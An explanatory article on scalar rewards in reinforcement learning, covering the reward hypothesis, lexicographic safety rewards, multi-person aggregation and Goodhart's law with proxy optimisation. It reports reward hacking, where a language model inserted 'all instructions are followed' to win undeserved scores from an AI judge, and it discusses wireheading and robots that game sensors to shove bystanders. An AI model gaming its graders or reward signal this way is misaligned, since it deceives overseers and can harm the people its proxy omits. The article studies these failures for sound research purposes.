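# Scalar reward and other-regarding values in reinforcement learning: wireheading, proxy optimisation and proposed remedies

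## What is a reward signal, and what would it mean for an agent to value other people's outcomes?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to increase its reward, a single number it receives after each action. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play Go and poker, to control the cooling of data centres and, more recently, to train the language models behind chat assistants. The designer decides what to reward, and the agent learns from experience which actions to take.

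An agent that acts among people will help some of them and harm others, but it is trained to seek reward. A designer may be able to choose a reward that leads the agent to care how those people fare. Or the agent may need something besides reward, such as a separate record of other people's interests or of moral norms. Which of these is right depends partly on what a reward is and partly on what "caring" could mean for a machine.

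### The loop and the return

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the agent observes its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. A scalar reward is a single number, which may be positive, negative or zero. In a maze, the designer often sets the reward to −1 for every step before the exit, so that faster escapes score higher. A chess program might get 1 for a win and 0 for everything else.

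Training optimises the total reward over time, called the return, not just the next reward. Most versions also discount rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay.

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A delivery robot is three steps from the end of a job. It loses 1 point on each step of travel and earns 10 on the step when it hands over the parcel, so its rewards are −1, −1 and 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. The robot could instead abandon the parcel and run an errand that earns 2 points immediately, with no rewards afterwards. Delivery is better when γ is 0.9, but if γ is 0.3, the return from delivery is only −1 − 0.3 + 0.9 = −0.4, so the errand is better even though nothing else has changed.

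When outcomes are uncertain, the agent maximises expected return, the average return over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. This matters when the agent can put someone at risk. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives a car a reward of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A drive with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the agent prefers it to staying parked, while the person in Knox's example would rather leave the car parked. The rewards rank the three outcomes correctly, but the penalty for a crash is too small relative to the reward for success to reflect that person's preference.

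### Purpose, function, signal and value

In everyday use, "reward" can mean the designer's purpose, the reward function or the reward signal, and these can differ. Suppose the designer of a delivery robot wants parcels to reach their owners without anyone getting hurt. She represents that purpose with a reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to events or states, such as −1 per step and 10 per delivery. The reward signal is the number the robot actually receives at a given step, which also depends on its sensors and software. If a faulty scanner counts a parcel left at the wrong door as a delivery, the robot still receives 10 points, even though the customer didn't get the parcel.

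From many such signals the agent learns a value function, which estimates future reward, and a policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Values differ from rewards because they include the rewards still to come. In the example above, the robot's first two steps each bring −1, yet a well-trained value function gives the starting point a value of 6.2, the next point 8 and the last point before the door 10. The agent learns these values through small corrections. If the agent currently rates the starting point at 5, then moves, receives −1 and arrives at a point it rates at 8, this suggests that the start is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. It then shifts the old estimate a fraction of the way towards 6.2, perhaps a tenth, to 5.12. Some methods choose actions directly from such estimates, while others adjust the policy itself, making an action more likely when it led to more reward than usual.

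Authors draw these distinctions differently. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that some texts treat the reward function and the reward signal as identical, while others treat the signal as limited and perhaps distorted information about a "true" reward function that represents the designer's real goals. This "true" function is close to what this section calls the purpose. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) separates the designer, who holds the preferences, from the agent, which receives the learning signal, and allows the designer to observe more than the agent does. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) treats reward as a function of the agent's actions and observations rather than a special signal from the environment. Under that treatment, an injury to another person that leaves no trace in the agent's observations cannot change its reward.

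A fairly simple test can reveal a gap between a reward function and its purpose. For Knox, a reward function is perfectly aligned when it ranks outcomes, including gambles over outcomes, in the same order as the person it is meant to serve. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for a crash. Four good stretches followed by a crash score 3, while staying parked scores 0. In a 2023 review, Knox and four co-authors made this comparison for published autonomous driving reward functions. The comparison was possible for nine of them, and seven of those scored the crash higher than staying parked. Researchers had written these functions, and everyone in the field agrees that crashing is bad, so a lack of good intentions is unlikely to explain the problem.

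### Rewards for language models

Language models fit the same loop, though a little awkwardly. The observation is the prompt plus any earlier text, and the action is the response, but it is harder to decide where the reward should come from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, calculates the probability of a choice from the difference between two scores, so people should pick a response that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. For mathematics and programming, a checking program can replace the reward model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes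 how the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ran generated code against test cases, and how a reproduction of that model added a reward for correct format to the reward for a correct answer. Such checks don't reward qualities they don't test. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from them alone, mixed languages in its output, and the developers added examples and preference data at later stages. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that, for open-ended tasks, many developers now have another language model mark a response against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and then combine the marks into a scalar. The reward in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) combines rubric marks and program checks in a ratio of nine to one.

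Knox doubts that the score in RLHF is a reward function in the usual sense, since it comes from people's comparisons rather than a measure of outcomes. But the distinction between purpose and signal applies to it just as it does to an ordinary reward. A learned reward model is an approximation, and, in the words of *What Broke & Why* (2026), one "the policy can find the holes in". *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports an example from training a model to follow instructions, with a second model as the judge. Early in training, the first model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave those answers undeserved high scores. Adding two criteria that told the judge to look for such tricks fixed the problem in those experiments. This is a mild case of reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on a measurable proxy for the purpose in a way that fails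 the purpose.

### Three senses of valuing someone's outcome

When a bystander is in the delivery robot's way, the robot can wait one step for her to pass, which gives the same rewards as before (−1, −1 and 10), or try to push past her and arrive a step sooner. In the first case, the robot is so light that a collision tips it over and ends the job. Pushing then returns −1 and waiting returns 6.2. After enough training, the robot waits for pedestrians every time, and someone watching might well call it considerate.

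Then the manufacturer fits a heavier base. The robot now stays upright in a collision, and pushing past the bystander returns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The reward function never referred to her, and further training will teach the robot to shove. Its earlier behaviour was good for her only by chance, and this incidental benefit is the weakest sense in which an agent might "value" another's outcome.

A rewarded concern is stronger because the other person's outcome enters the reward function. Suppose the designer subtracts 20 points whenever the bumper registers contact with a person. Pushing past now returns −21 + 9 = −12, so the robot waits again. This time it waits because of what would happen to her, or at least because of what the bumper would detect.

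Next the bumper sensor fails, and the robot has learned that it has failed. Contact costs nothing any more.

| Situation | Return from waiting | Return from pushing past |
|---|---|---|
| A collision tips the robot over | 6.2 | −1 |
| A heavier robot stays upright | 6.2 | 8 |
| Contact at the bumper costs 20 | 6.2 | −12 |
| The bumper sensor has failed | 6.2 | 8 |

A robot that chooses by expected return alone will now push. A robot that still waits, giving up 1.8 points, illustrates an other-regarding value, a motive for which the bystander's outcome matters in itself and not only as a means to the agent's own reward. The light robot gave the bystander the full benefit of waiting, but only incidentally, because it had no such motive. Years of faultless conduct on the pavement would not have revealed the difference, because waiting also had the higher expected return.

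Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, draw a related distinction between human goals that are terminal, meaning ends in themselves, and those that are instrumental, meaning means to an end. The reward functions that people write or teach often express a mixture of both. The penalty for bumper contact is such a mixture, because the designer wants to avoid bruises and believes that bumpers are a good way to detect them.

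Even when every sensor works, an agent whose reward includes someone's outcome may still treat that person badly, because the outcome may have too little weight. One published reward function for crossing junctions, which Knox reproduces, subtracts 10 for a collision, adds 1 for reaching the far side, and applies a small time penalty. Ignoring the time penalty, a car that crashes on one crossing in twelve still gets more reward than one that never sets off. The collision penalty is therefore arguably too small, given the harm to people in the other car.

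One complication with the last row of the table is that a real robot might keep waiting after the sensor fails simply because training made waiting a habit. It is hard to say whether that would amount to caring. If the robot keeps learning, it will occasionally push past someone as an experiment, receive a higher return and gradually learn to push, which suggests that the habit depended on continued reward. But an agent that had stopped learning, or one that avoided such experiments because it foresaw their effect on the bystander, could keep the disposition indefinitely, since a learned value function can outlast the rewards that formed it.

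Researchers disagree about how far trained agents aim at reward at all. On one view, reward only strengthens whatever led up to it, and the agent may end up aiming for pavements without injuries, tidy deliveries, or something nobody intended. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the pseudonymous writer Gwern's contrary view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. If Gwern is right, the robot with the dead bumper will in most cases push. An agent that aims at reward may also seize control of the signal or its source, which is called wireheading.

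### A separate moral representation

One response to the broken bumper is to stop relying on reward for this job and give the agent a moral representation. This is a part of the agent that encodes others' interests or moral norms separately from its estimate of reward. A reasonable, testable reading of "separately" is that the estimate of reward could change while the moral representation stayed the same. In the robot, it might be a module that recognises people through the camera and removes "push past" from the available actions, whatever return the value function predicts.

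*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) describes a working "normative supervisor" written in a formal logic of obligation. The supervisor checks the actions open to a learning agent against a set of norms and passes on only those that comply. If no action satisfies every norm, it falls back on a looser set of permissible actions. The agent then learns to earn reward by choosing among the remaining actions.

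Other designs in the same survey put the moral content into the reward instead, for instance by rewarding an agent in a game for the total welfare of all players. Constitutional AI, a method for training language models, does this less obviously. Its principles are explicit sentences, but they guide another model's judgements, which the model being trained receives as reward. By the definition above, this is a carefully written reward and not a moral representation, although the trained model may have formed such a representation internally.

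Giving an agent a separate supervising part does not settle whether it cares about other people. The supervised robot doesn't shove the bystander even when shoving would earn more reward, but that is because it no longer has the option. It may not help a person who has fallen over if the wording of the norms doesn't quite cover that case. It also depends on its camera, as the other robot depended on its bumper.

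The first of two positions is that a single well-designed reward is enough. A designer can add terms for other people's outcomes, improve the sensors, train in varied situations and expect concern for others to become part of how the agent evaluates everything. Defenders of this position can appeal to the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. They can also make a practical argument, reported by Tennant and colleagues, that ethical reasoning an agent acquires along with its other abilities may be harder to remove than a component added afterwards.

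The second position is that a single reward is not enough, however good the designer. Some supporters object to reducing outcomes to a single number. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a scalar reward forces a ranking on every pair of outcomes, including goods such as happiness and justice that may have no common measure. Others would accept that the right number exists but doubt that training on it produces the right motive, because any reward an agent can learn from has to pass through something like a bumper. They think the agent needs another source of reasons to wait, one that still works when waiting no longer brings reward.

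## Which goals can a single number express?

A designer who plans to make a robot considerate through reward alone is relying on the reward hypothesis, the claim that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising expected total reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed it, in 2004 according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. The hypothesis implies that some reward function captures even a goal like "deliver the parcels, but never at a pedestrian's expense", and the designer's job is to find it. If the hypothesis is false, some goals cannot be expressed as reward however careful the designer is, and concern for other people might be one of them.

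In *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), Sutton and three co-authors make the more ambitious proposal that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". In their example, a squirrel that only wants to be less hungry needs perception to pick out good nuts, memory to find where it buried them, and social intelligence to bluff other squirrels about the hiding places. They expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities, as long as the environment is rich enough.

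"Reward is enough" warns in a footnote against confusing its claim with the reward hypothesis. The reward hypothesis is about whether every goal has a matching reward, while the reward-is-enough claim is about the abilities an agent picks up while pursuing any one such goal. Those abilities give little assurance that the agent will treat people well. The squirrel in the paper's example understands other squirrels well enough to deceive them, and an agent might come to understand people in the same way. Whether a reward can represent concern for others depends on the reward hypothesis.

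### Five conditions on a goal

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* turns Sutton's claim into a theorem. It treats a goal as a preference ordering over histories and gambles between them, where a history is the full sequence of observations and actions. A reward function captures the goal if it ranks the agent's policies in the same order as the goal does. The reward must also be Markov, meaning it depends only on the agent's latest observation and action.

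Under these definitions, a Markov reward for a goal exists if and only if the goal satisfies five axioms. Four of them (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. The paper adds the fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Each axiom rules out some goals, including at least one that is moral or at least sounds moral.

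Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, either one is better or they are equally good. Being indifferent is different from having no view. Someone indifferent between an apple and a banana will take the apple if it comes with a penny, but a judge torn between a just sentence and a merciful one may be just as torn after a small improvement to either. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as length or mass. The same difficulty arises in designing a care robot that must weigh a resident's privacy against her safety. Its reward function will contain a rate of exchange between the two, even if nobody involved believes there is one.

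Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats this as part of having a coherent goal, but a robot that defers to other people can easily violate it. Suppose a household robot does whatever most of its three residents prefer. The first resident's ranking, from best to worst, is walk, film, game. The second's is film, game, walk, and the third's is game, walk, film. Two of the three prefer the walk to the film, two prefer the film to the game, and two prefer the game to the walk. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, so the designer has to break it, for instance by taking into account how strongly each resident feels.

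Under independence, if A is better than B, then a coin toss that yields A on heads must be better than one that yields B on heads, provided both yield the same thing on tails. A preference for fairness can violate this. For example, a hospital robot has one dose of a drug and two equally ill patients, Ann and Ben. Its designer doesn't mind who gets the dose but would much rather the robot tossed a coin than picked someone. Under independence, if giving the dose to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, a coin toss between them is exactly as good as either. The usual fix is to count the toss as part of the history, so that "Ben got it after a fair toss" and "the robot picked Ben" become different outcomes.

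A limit on average harm is harder to express as a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that maximising reward while keeping average harm within a limit can violate independence. An option that breaks the limit by itself may satisfy it when mixed with something safer, so its ranking depends on what it is mixed with.

Temporal γ-indifference concerns time. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. Writing u for the value of a history, the axiom amounts to

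u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. A step can make the difference between two futures smaller, or erase it, but can't reverse which one is better.

A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can't always express taking turns. Suppose a robot visits Ann and Ben twice, bringing one orange each time, and its designer wants each of them to get one. The second orange should go to whoever didn't get the first. If the robot's latest observation doesn't record who that was, giving the second orange to Ben earns the same reward whether or not he got the first, so it can't be the better choice in one case and the worse in the other. Promises and debts raise the same problem, because what the robot ought to do now depends on what it did earlier.

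Letting the reward depend on the past solves this problem. The four older axioms alone guarantee a utility for every history, so a designer could reward each step with the change in utility it brings. Such a reward may depend on a complete record of the past, which a real agent might not be able to store or use. In the oranges example, though, it is enough to record who got the last one, and many moral goals that depend on the past probably need only a modest record.

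When all five axioms hold, the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. The rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor. The designer can therefore double every reward without changing the goal, but raising the penalty for an injury while keeping the reward for a delivery the same would change it.

### The price of a death

The continuity axiom causes the most trouble for morality. It requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

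Suppose a self-driving delivery van loses 1,000 points if it kills someone. A manoeuvre with a 0.1% risk of a death has an expected penalty of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 point, so a van maximising expected reward will take that risk for any gain above 1 point. If the manoeuvre earns 2 points by getting the van there early, then over a thousand trips the van kills one person on average and still has an expected net gain of 1,000 points.

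An obvious response is to raise the penalty. The table gives the van three options and shows its expected reward under two penalties.

| Option | Risk of a death | Gain | Expected reward, penalty 1,000 | Expected reward, penalty 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the quiet road | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 4.999 | 4 |
| Take the busy road | 1 in 1,000 | 12 | 11 | −988 |

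The van takes the busy road under the smaller penalty and the quiet road under the larger one, but neither penalty keeps it parked. With any finite penalty, the van will accept a small enough risk in exchange for 5 points. An infinite penalty doesn't help much either, because both roads then score minus infinity, even if the risk is one in a million on one road and one in a thousand on the other.

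A designer who believes that no delivery justifies any risk to life would rank staying parked first, the quiet road second and the busy road last. Her ranking has no break-even point, because a trip with no risk would be better than staying parked and a trip with even the slightest risk would be worse. Her goal therefore violates continuity, and no scalar reward expresses it in general.

Few people, if any, may really want to avoid every risk of death whatever the benefit. People accept a small risk of a fatal crash when they drive to the shops for milk, and a delivery van that had to avoid every such risk could never be used. When people say that nothing justifies killing, they usually mean killing on purpose, but a reward that only counts deaths gives the same score to a deliberate killing and an accident. Continuity therefore seems a reasonable condition for everyday risks. It is a problem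 for the few things that a designer really does not want traded for any amount of anything else.

### Putting safety first

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what follows from dropping the continuity axiom while keeping completeness, transitivity and independence. Each option still has a utility, but that utility is a list of numbers. The agent compares these lists in lexicographic order, which means it compares the first entries and moves on to the second only if the first are equal.

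A single number can't reproduce such an order when both entries vary continuously. Suppose every combination of risk and gain had a score. For each level of risk, the scores for a small gain and a large gain are the ends of an interval. Intervals for different risks can't overlap, because the option with less risk always scores higher, so each interval must contain a different fraction. But there are more levels of risk than there are fractions, so no such scoring is possible.

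Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how long the lists need to be. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a condition under which they need only two numbers. Their "Safety First" axiom assumes an outcome so bad that a gamble with any chance of it, however small, is worse than every gamble without it. Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes. The agent then needs one number for the probability of avoiding the disaster and another for the expected utility if the disaster doesn't happen. For the van, this gives the designer's ranking, with the parked van first and the busy road last.

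The result extends to sequences of steps. A disaster ends the sequence, and each earlier reward is multiplied by the chance that no disaster follows it. A reward of 10 followed by a 20% chance of disaster counts as 8. Since all disasters share the same utility and nothing after them matters, one death is as bad as ten in this two-number version. A designer who considers ten deaths worse would need a first number that reflects the difference, such as the expected number of deaths.

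The lexicographic approach has technical advantages over a constraint, the more common way of protecting a second objective. Shakerinava and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on discounting, that a lexicographic problem with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise and is best from every starting point. A constrained problem may have neither property. In their example of a route past a danger zone, an agent that is penalised for risk cuts across a corner of the zone to save distance, while a lexicographic agent goes round.

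If reducing risk has absolute priority, however, the second number would rarely matter, because a learned estimate of risk is almost never exactly equal for two options. The van would give up a day's deliveries to reduce the risk by a billionth. Some earlier algorithms allow a little slack in each objective, which makes the van usable again by allowing some risk. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals which permit no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

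They also note that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. If the smallest difference in risk between any two of the van's options were 0.1%, and the van could gain at most 50 points, a penalty above 50,000 points would lead to the same choices as the lexicographic rule. On public roads, a designer knows neither figure. The limit on scalar reward therefore matters most for agents that will meet situations their designers didn't foresee.

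### Several people's interests in one number

A goal that concerns other people usually involves several people whose interests conflict. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study an agent with several reward functions and a rule for ranking policies by the expected return from each. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. If each reward function stands for one person's interests, this result is close to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Skalse and Abate generalise. Harsanyi showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

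Suppose the designer wants the robot to favour the worst-off person instead. One policy gives Ann and Ben 4 points each, a second gives Ann 10 and Ben nothing, and a third gives Ben 10 and Ann nothing. Her rule ranks the equal policy first. With positive weights a and b, the equal policy scores 4(a + b), but the better of the two unequal policies scores at least 5(a + b), so no weighted sum can reproduce her ranking. Skalse and Abate show that lexicographic rules, constraints and rules that count how many people reach a threshold also cannot be expressed this way, except in degenerate cases.

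A scalar reward can still express concern for whoever ends up worst off, though not for whoever has the worst prospects. The designer can include running totals for Ann and Ben in what the agent observes, then give a reward at the end equal to the smaller total. The equal policy then earns 4 and the lopsided ones earn 0. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the new rule uses the expected value of the smaller total, not the smaller of the two expected totals. The difference matters if the robot tosses a coin between the two lopsided policies. Ann and Ben can then each expect 5 points, so the coin toss beats the equal policy under the original rule. Under the new rule it earns 0, because one of them always ends up with nothing.

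Skalse and Abate also consider goals about what an agent could have done, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A Markov reward typically can't express such goals. Leaving a patient free to change her mind is arguably a goal of this kind, since that freedom may matter even if she never uses it.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already approached the question by starting from the behaviour a designer wants. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and must convey it through reward. Alice might define the task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each kind of definition, they prove that no Markov reward can express certain tasks.

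One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Bob may always go north or always go east, but he may not mix the two. His state records only his position, so no reward can make all four single-direction policies better than every mixture. A smaller example has two situations and two actions. Bob must choose a different action in each situation, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which situation. This has the same structure as the problem of Ann, Ben and the oranges.

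Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became more varied. Random tasks in such small environments are weak evidence about the tasks people care about, but they suggest that the failures aren't confined to contrived examples. Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which may matter more for an agent that works in many places.

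The reply in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* is convincing when it argues that goals should be preferences over histories, not over policies. On this view, the task with two situations violates temporal γ-indifference, and later work by Abel and others resolves the violation by enlarging the state, much as the note about the oranges does.

The reply is less convincing for another of their examples, in which Alice prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state Bob never reaches. No reward can separate the policies, because they lead to identical histories, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* rules the preference out by assumption. That assumption is sensible for most engineering purposes. But the robot described earlier waits for pedestrians because contact at its bumper loses it 20 points, and its designer may well want a robot that would wait even if the bumper failed. If the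 bumper never fails, that robot has the same history as one that would not wait after a failure, so no reward can separate them.

The designer could answer that her preference is about the small chance of a failure, which makes it a preference over histories. That is probably true of most designers. But people also care what their friends would do in situations that never arise, and an other-regarding value is partly a disposition to act in certain ways in such situations. A reward can bear on that disposition only through the situations the agent actually encounters.

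A reward with several dimensions can express more tasks than a single number can. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional Markov reward that characterises it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* adds that expressing these extra tasks requires violating at least one axiom.

### Is one reward enough for intelligence?

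Specialists in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent receives several rewards at once, replied to Silver and colleagues. They argue that adding up objectives with fixed weights excludes some good compromises, and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order. Both points are correct, but some scalar rewards, such as the reward for the smaller total, are not weighted sums.

Silver and colleagues also said that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities, but when rewards arrive over time, this depends on what the agent observes. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. If the points arrive all at once, a designer can reward their square root, which gives an expected reward of 2.24 for the safe option and 1.66 for the gamble. If they arrive over many steps,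 the right reward for each new point depends on how many the agent already has, and a Markov reward can't express that unless the agent's observations include the running total.

None of this refutes the claim that reward is enough for intelligence. An agent could acquire every ability on Silver and colleagues' list from a reward that expresses one goal, even if no reward can express some other goals. The critics say that language and social intelligence are more likely to develop in an agent that balances several objectives, citing animals, which have separate drives for food, water and company. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the theorems don't support it.

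Their argument from changing goals is better. Suppose a self-driving car has learned from a single reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel, and then the price of fuel rises. The designer must rewrite the reward and the car must learn again. A car that had learned about each factor separately could change the weights and adapt at once. A single number could still describe what the designer wanted at any given moment, but it doesn't contain the information the car needs to adapt when her priorities change.

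The critics' greatest worry is safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns 1 point for every round pebble it collects and that might, in time, persuade people to help or build a corporation to collect more. To the critics this resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. But the danger in both examples comes mostly from leaving people out of the reward. An agent with separate rewards for pebbles and for speed would be no safer, and one with a single reward that included a heavy penalty for harming people would probably be safer than either. The critics still have a practical point, because designers will get the balance wrong at first, and separate objectives make it easier to see which trade-off went wrong and to correct it.

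### Expressing concern and producing it

In one sense, a single number can express almost any goal. Skalse and Abate note that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes that policy the best one. If a designer could write down what a considerate robot would do in every state, she could give it 1 point for doing that and 0 for anything else. Skalse and Abate regard this version of the problem as trivial. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. For example, the reward should favour a robot that shoves someone once a year over one that does so every day.

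Even a reward that ranks every policy correctly only scores behaviour. Abel and colleagues separate the designer's task from the reward signal that conveys it, and they leave aside how the signal affects the agent's learning. They list as future work whether reward can induce "the right kinds of attributes of cognition, not just behavior". In the field generally, the designer looks for a reward whose maximum would be good, and the algorithm looks for that maximum. Neither job includes finding out what the agent cares about after training.

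A designer who subtracts 20 points from a robot's reward when its bumper registers contact has expressed a concern for pedestrians, though a crude one. One robot trained on that reward might learn to avoid hurting people, and another might learn to keep its bumper from registering contact. While the bumper works, the two can behave identically and collect the same reward, so training on that reward does not favour the robot that cares about people.

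## Why does optimising a proxy defeat the purpose it stood for?

The robot's penalty for bumper contact is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the designer's wish that nobody gets hurt. She saw contact and injury occur together in robots that had not yet learned to avoid the penalty, but the connection may not hold in robots that have.

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original version, from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy: an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the popular version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Neither version explains why a proxy might help for a while and then do harm, which is a common pattern in machine learning. A small calculation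 shows one way this can happen.

### A hundred units of effort

A delivery robot has 100 units of effort to divide between making deliveries and looking after a bystander, for instance by slowing down and leaving her room on the pavement. Let a be the effort put into deliveries and b the effort put into the bystander's welfare. The designer's true value is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, which gives diminishing returns because doubling either amount adds about 0.69, whether from 1 to 2 or from 40 to 80. Deliveries are easier to measure than the bystander's welfare, so the designer uses ln a alone as the reward.

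| Deliveries (a) | Bystander (b) | Proxy reward, ln a | True value, ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 3.00 | 5.99 |
| 80 | 20 | 4.38 | 7.38 |
| 95 | 5 | 4.55 | 6.16 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |

The robot starts with 60 of its 100 units of effort idle. Training moves these into deliveries first, which takes nothing from the bystander, so the proxy and the true value rise together. Once the robot spends 80 units on deliveries and 20 on the bystander, none are idle, and any further units for deliveries must come from the bystander's share. Going from 80 to 99 units on deliveries adds only 0.21 to the reward and subtracts 3.00 from the bystander's term. Beyond about 96 units on deliveries, the true value is lower than it was before training.

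A developer who checked the robot's progress at 80 and 20 would have found that every gain in reward had been an equal gain in true value. That record is no guide to the next stage of training, because b had never changed. None of this requires the robot to be hostile to the bystander, since it has no reason to leave her anything once taking her share can raise its reward.

The best division is 50 and 50, which has a true value of 7.82. A robot with ln a + ln b as its reward would find this division. That reward is also a single number, so the harm in this example comes from leaving b out, not from using a scalar.

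Designers typically leave other people's outcomes out of the proxy. A customer whose parcel is late complains, and the company records the complaint. A bystander has no account with the company and may not know whose robot it was. If she starts avoiding that pavement, nobody records it.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scarce effort is only one reason for a proxy and its purpose to separate. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

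In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for noise. This happens with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. If ability and noise are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, candidates who score 4 have an average ability of 2. Picking higher scorers still improves the team, but by less than the difference in scores.

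Extremal Goodhart arises when optimisation pushes the world into conditions unlike those in which the link between proxy and goal was observed. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was built to measure. Similarly, a robot with two bumper contacts a day is probably safer than one with ten, but a robot might get from two to zero by driving in the road.

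Causal Goodhart occurs when an agent changes the measure without advancing the goal. A teacher can raise test results by changing the marks, which teaches the pupils nothing. Similarly, a robot can reduce its bumper contacts by turning its side panel, which has no sensor, towards people.

The fourth mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, requires another agent with its own goals. In the usual story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. In reinforcement learning, the agent being trained can act like the breeders, because it has an incentive to raise the measure.

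Regressional Goodhart alone mostly leads to disappointing results, while the other mechanisms can leave people worse off than before. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) makes a related distinction between a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and a strong law, under which it is harmful. The paper proves that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. With a long tail, the highest scores may come mainly from enormous errors rather than good outcomes. For an agent that acts among people, an enormous error would be a high score for a course of action that badly injures someone. Long tails seem plausible there, since an injury can do far more harm than any delivery does good.

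### What happens to whatever the reward omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of the effort example. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's reward includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so lowering one attribute always makes it possible to raise another.

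They first show that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the reward leaves out is at its lowest possible value. This is because if the robot were still spending more effort on the bystander than it had to, it could get more reward by moving a little of that effort to deliveries, so it would not have settled.

The lowest value an unmentioned attribute can reach may be tolerable. If a law guaranteed the bystander 5 units, the robot would stop at 95 and 5, with a true value of 6.16, which is worse than 7.38 but better than the initial 5.99. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the outcome is worse than that. The first is, loosely, that a world pushed far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, typically because of diminishing returns. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough.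 When both hold, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually takes the person's utility below any given level. The effort example without the law meets both conditions. At b = 0.01 the true value is about 0, and it keeps falling as b shrinks.

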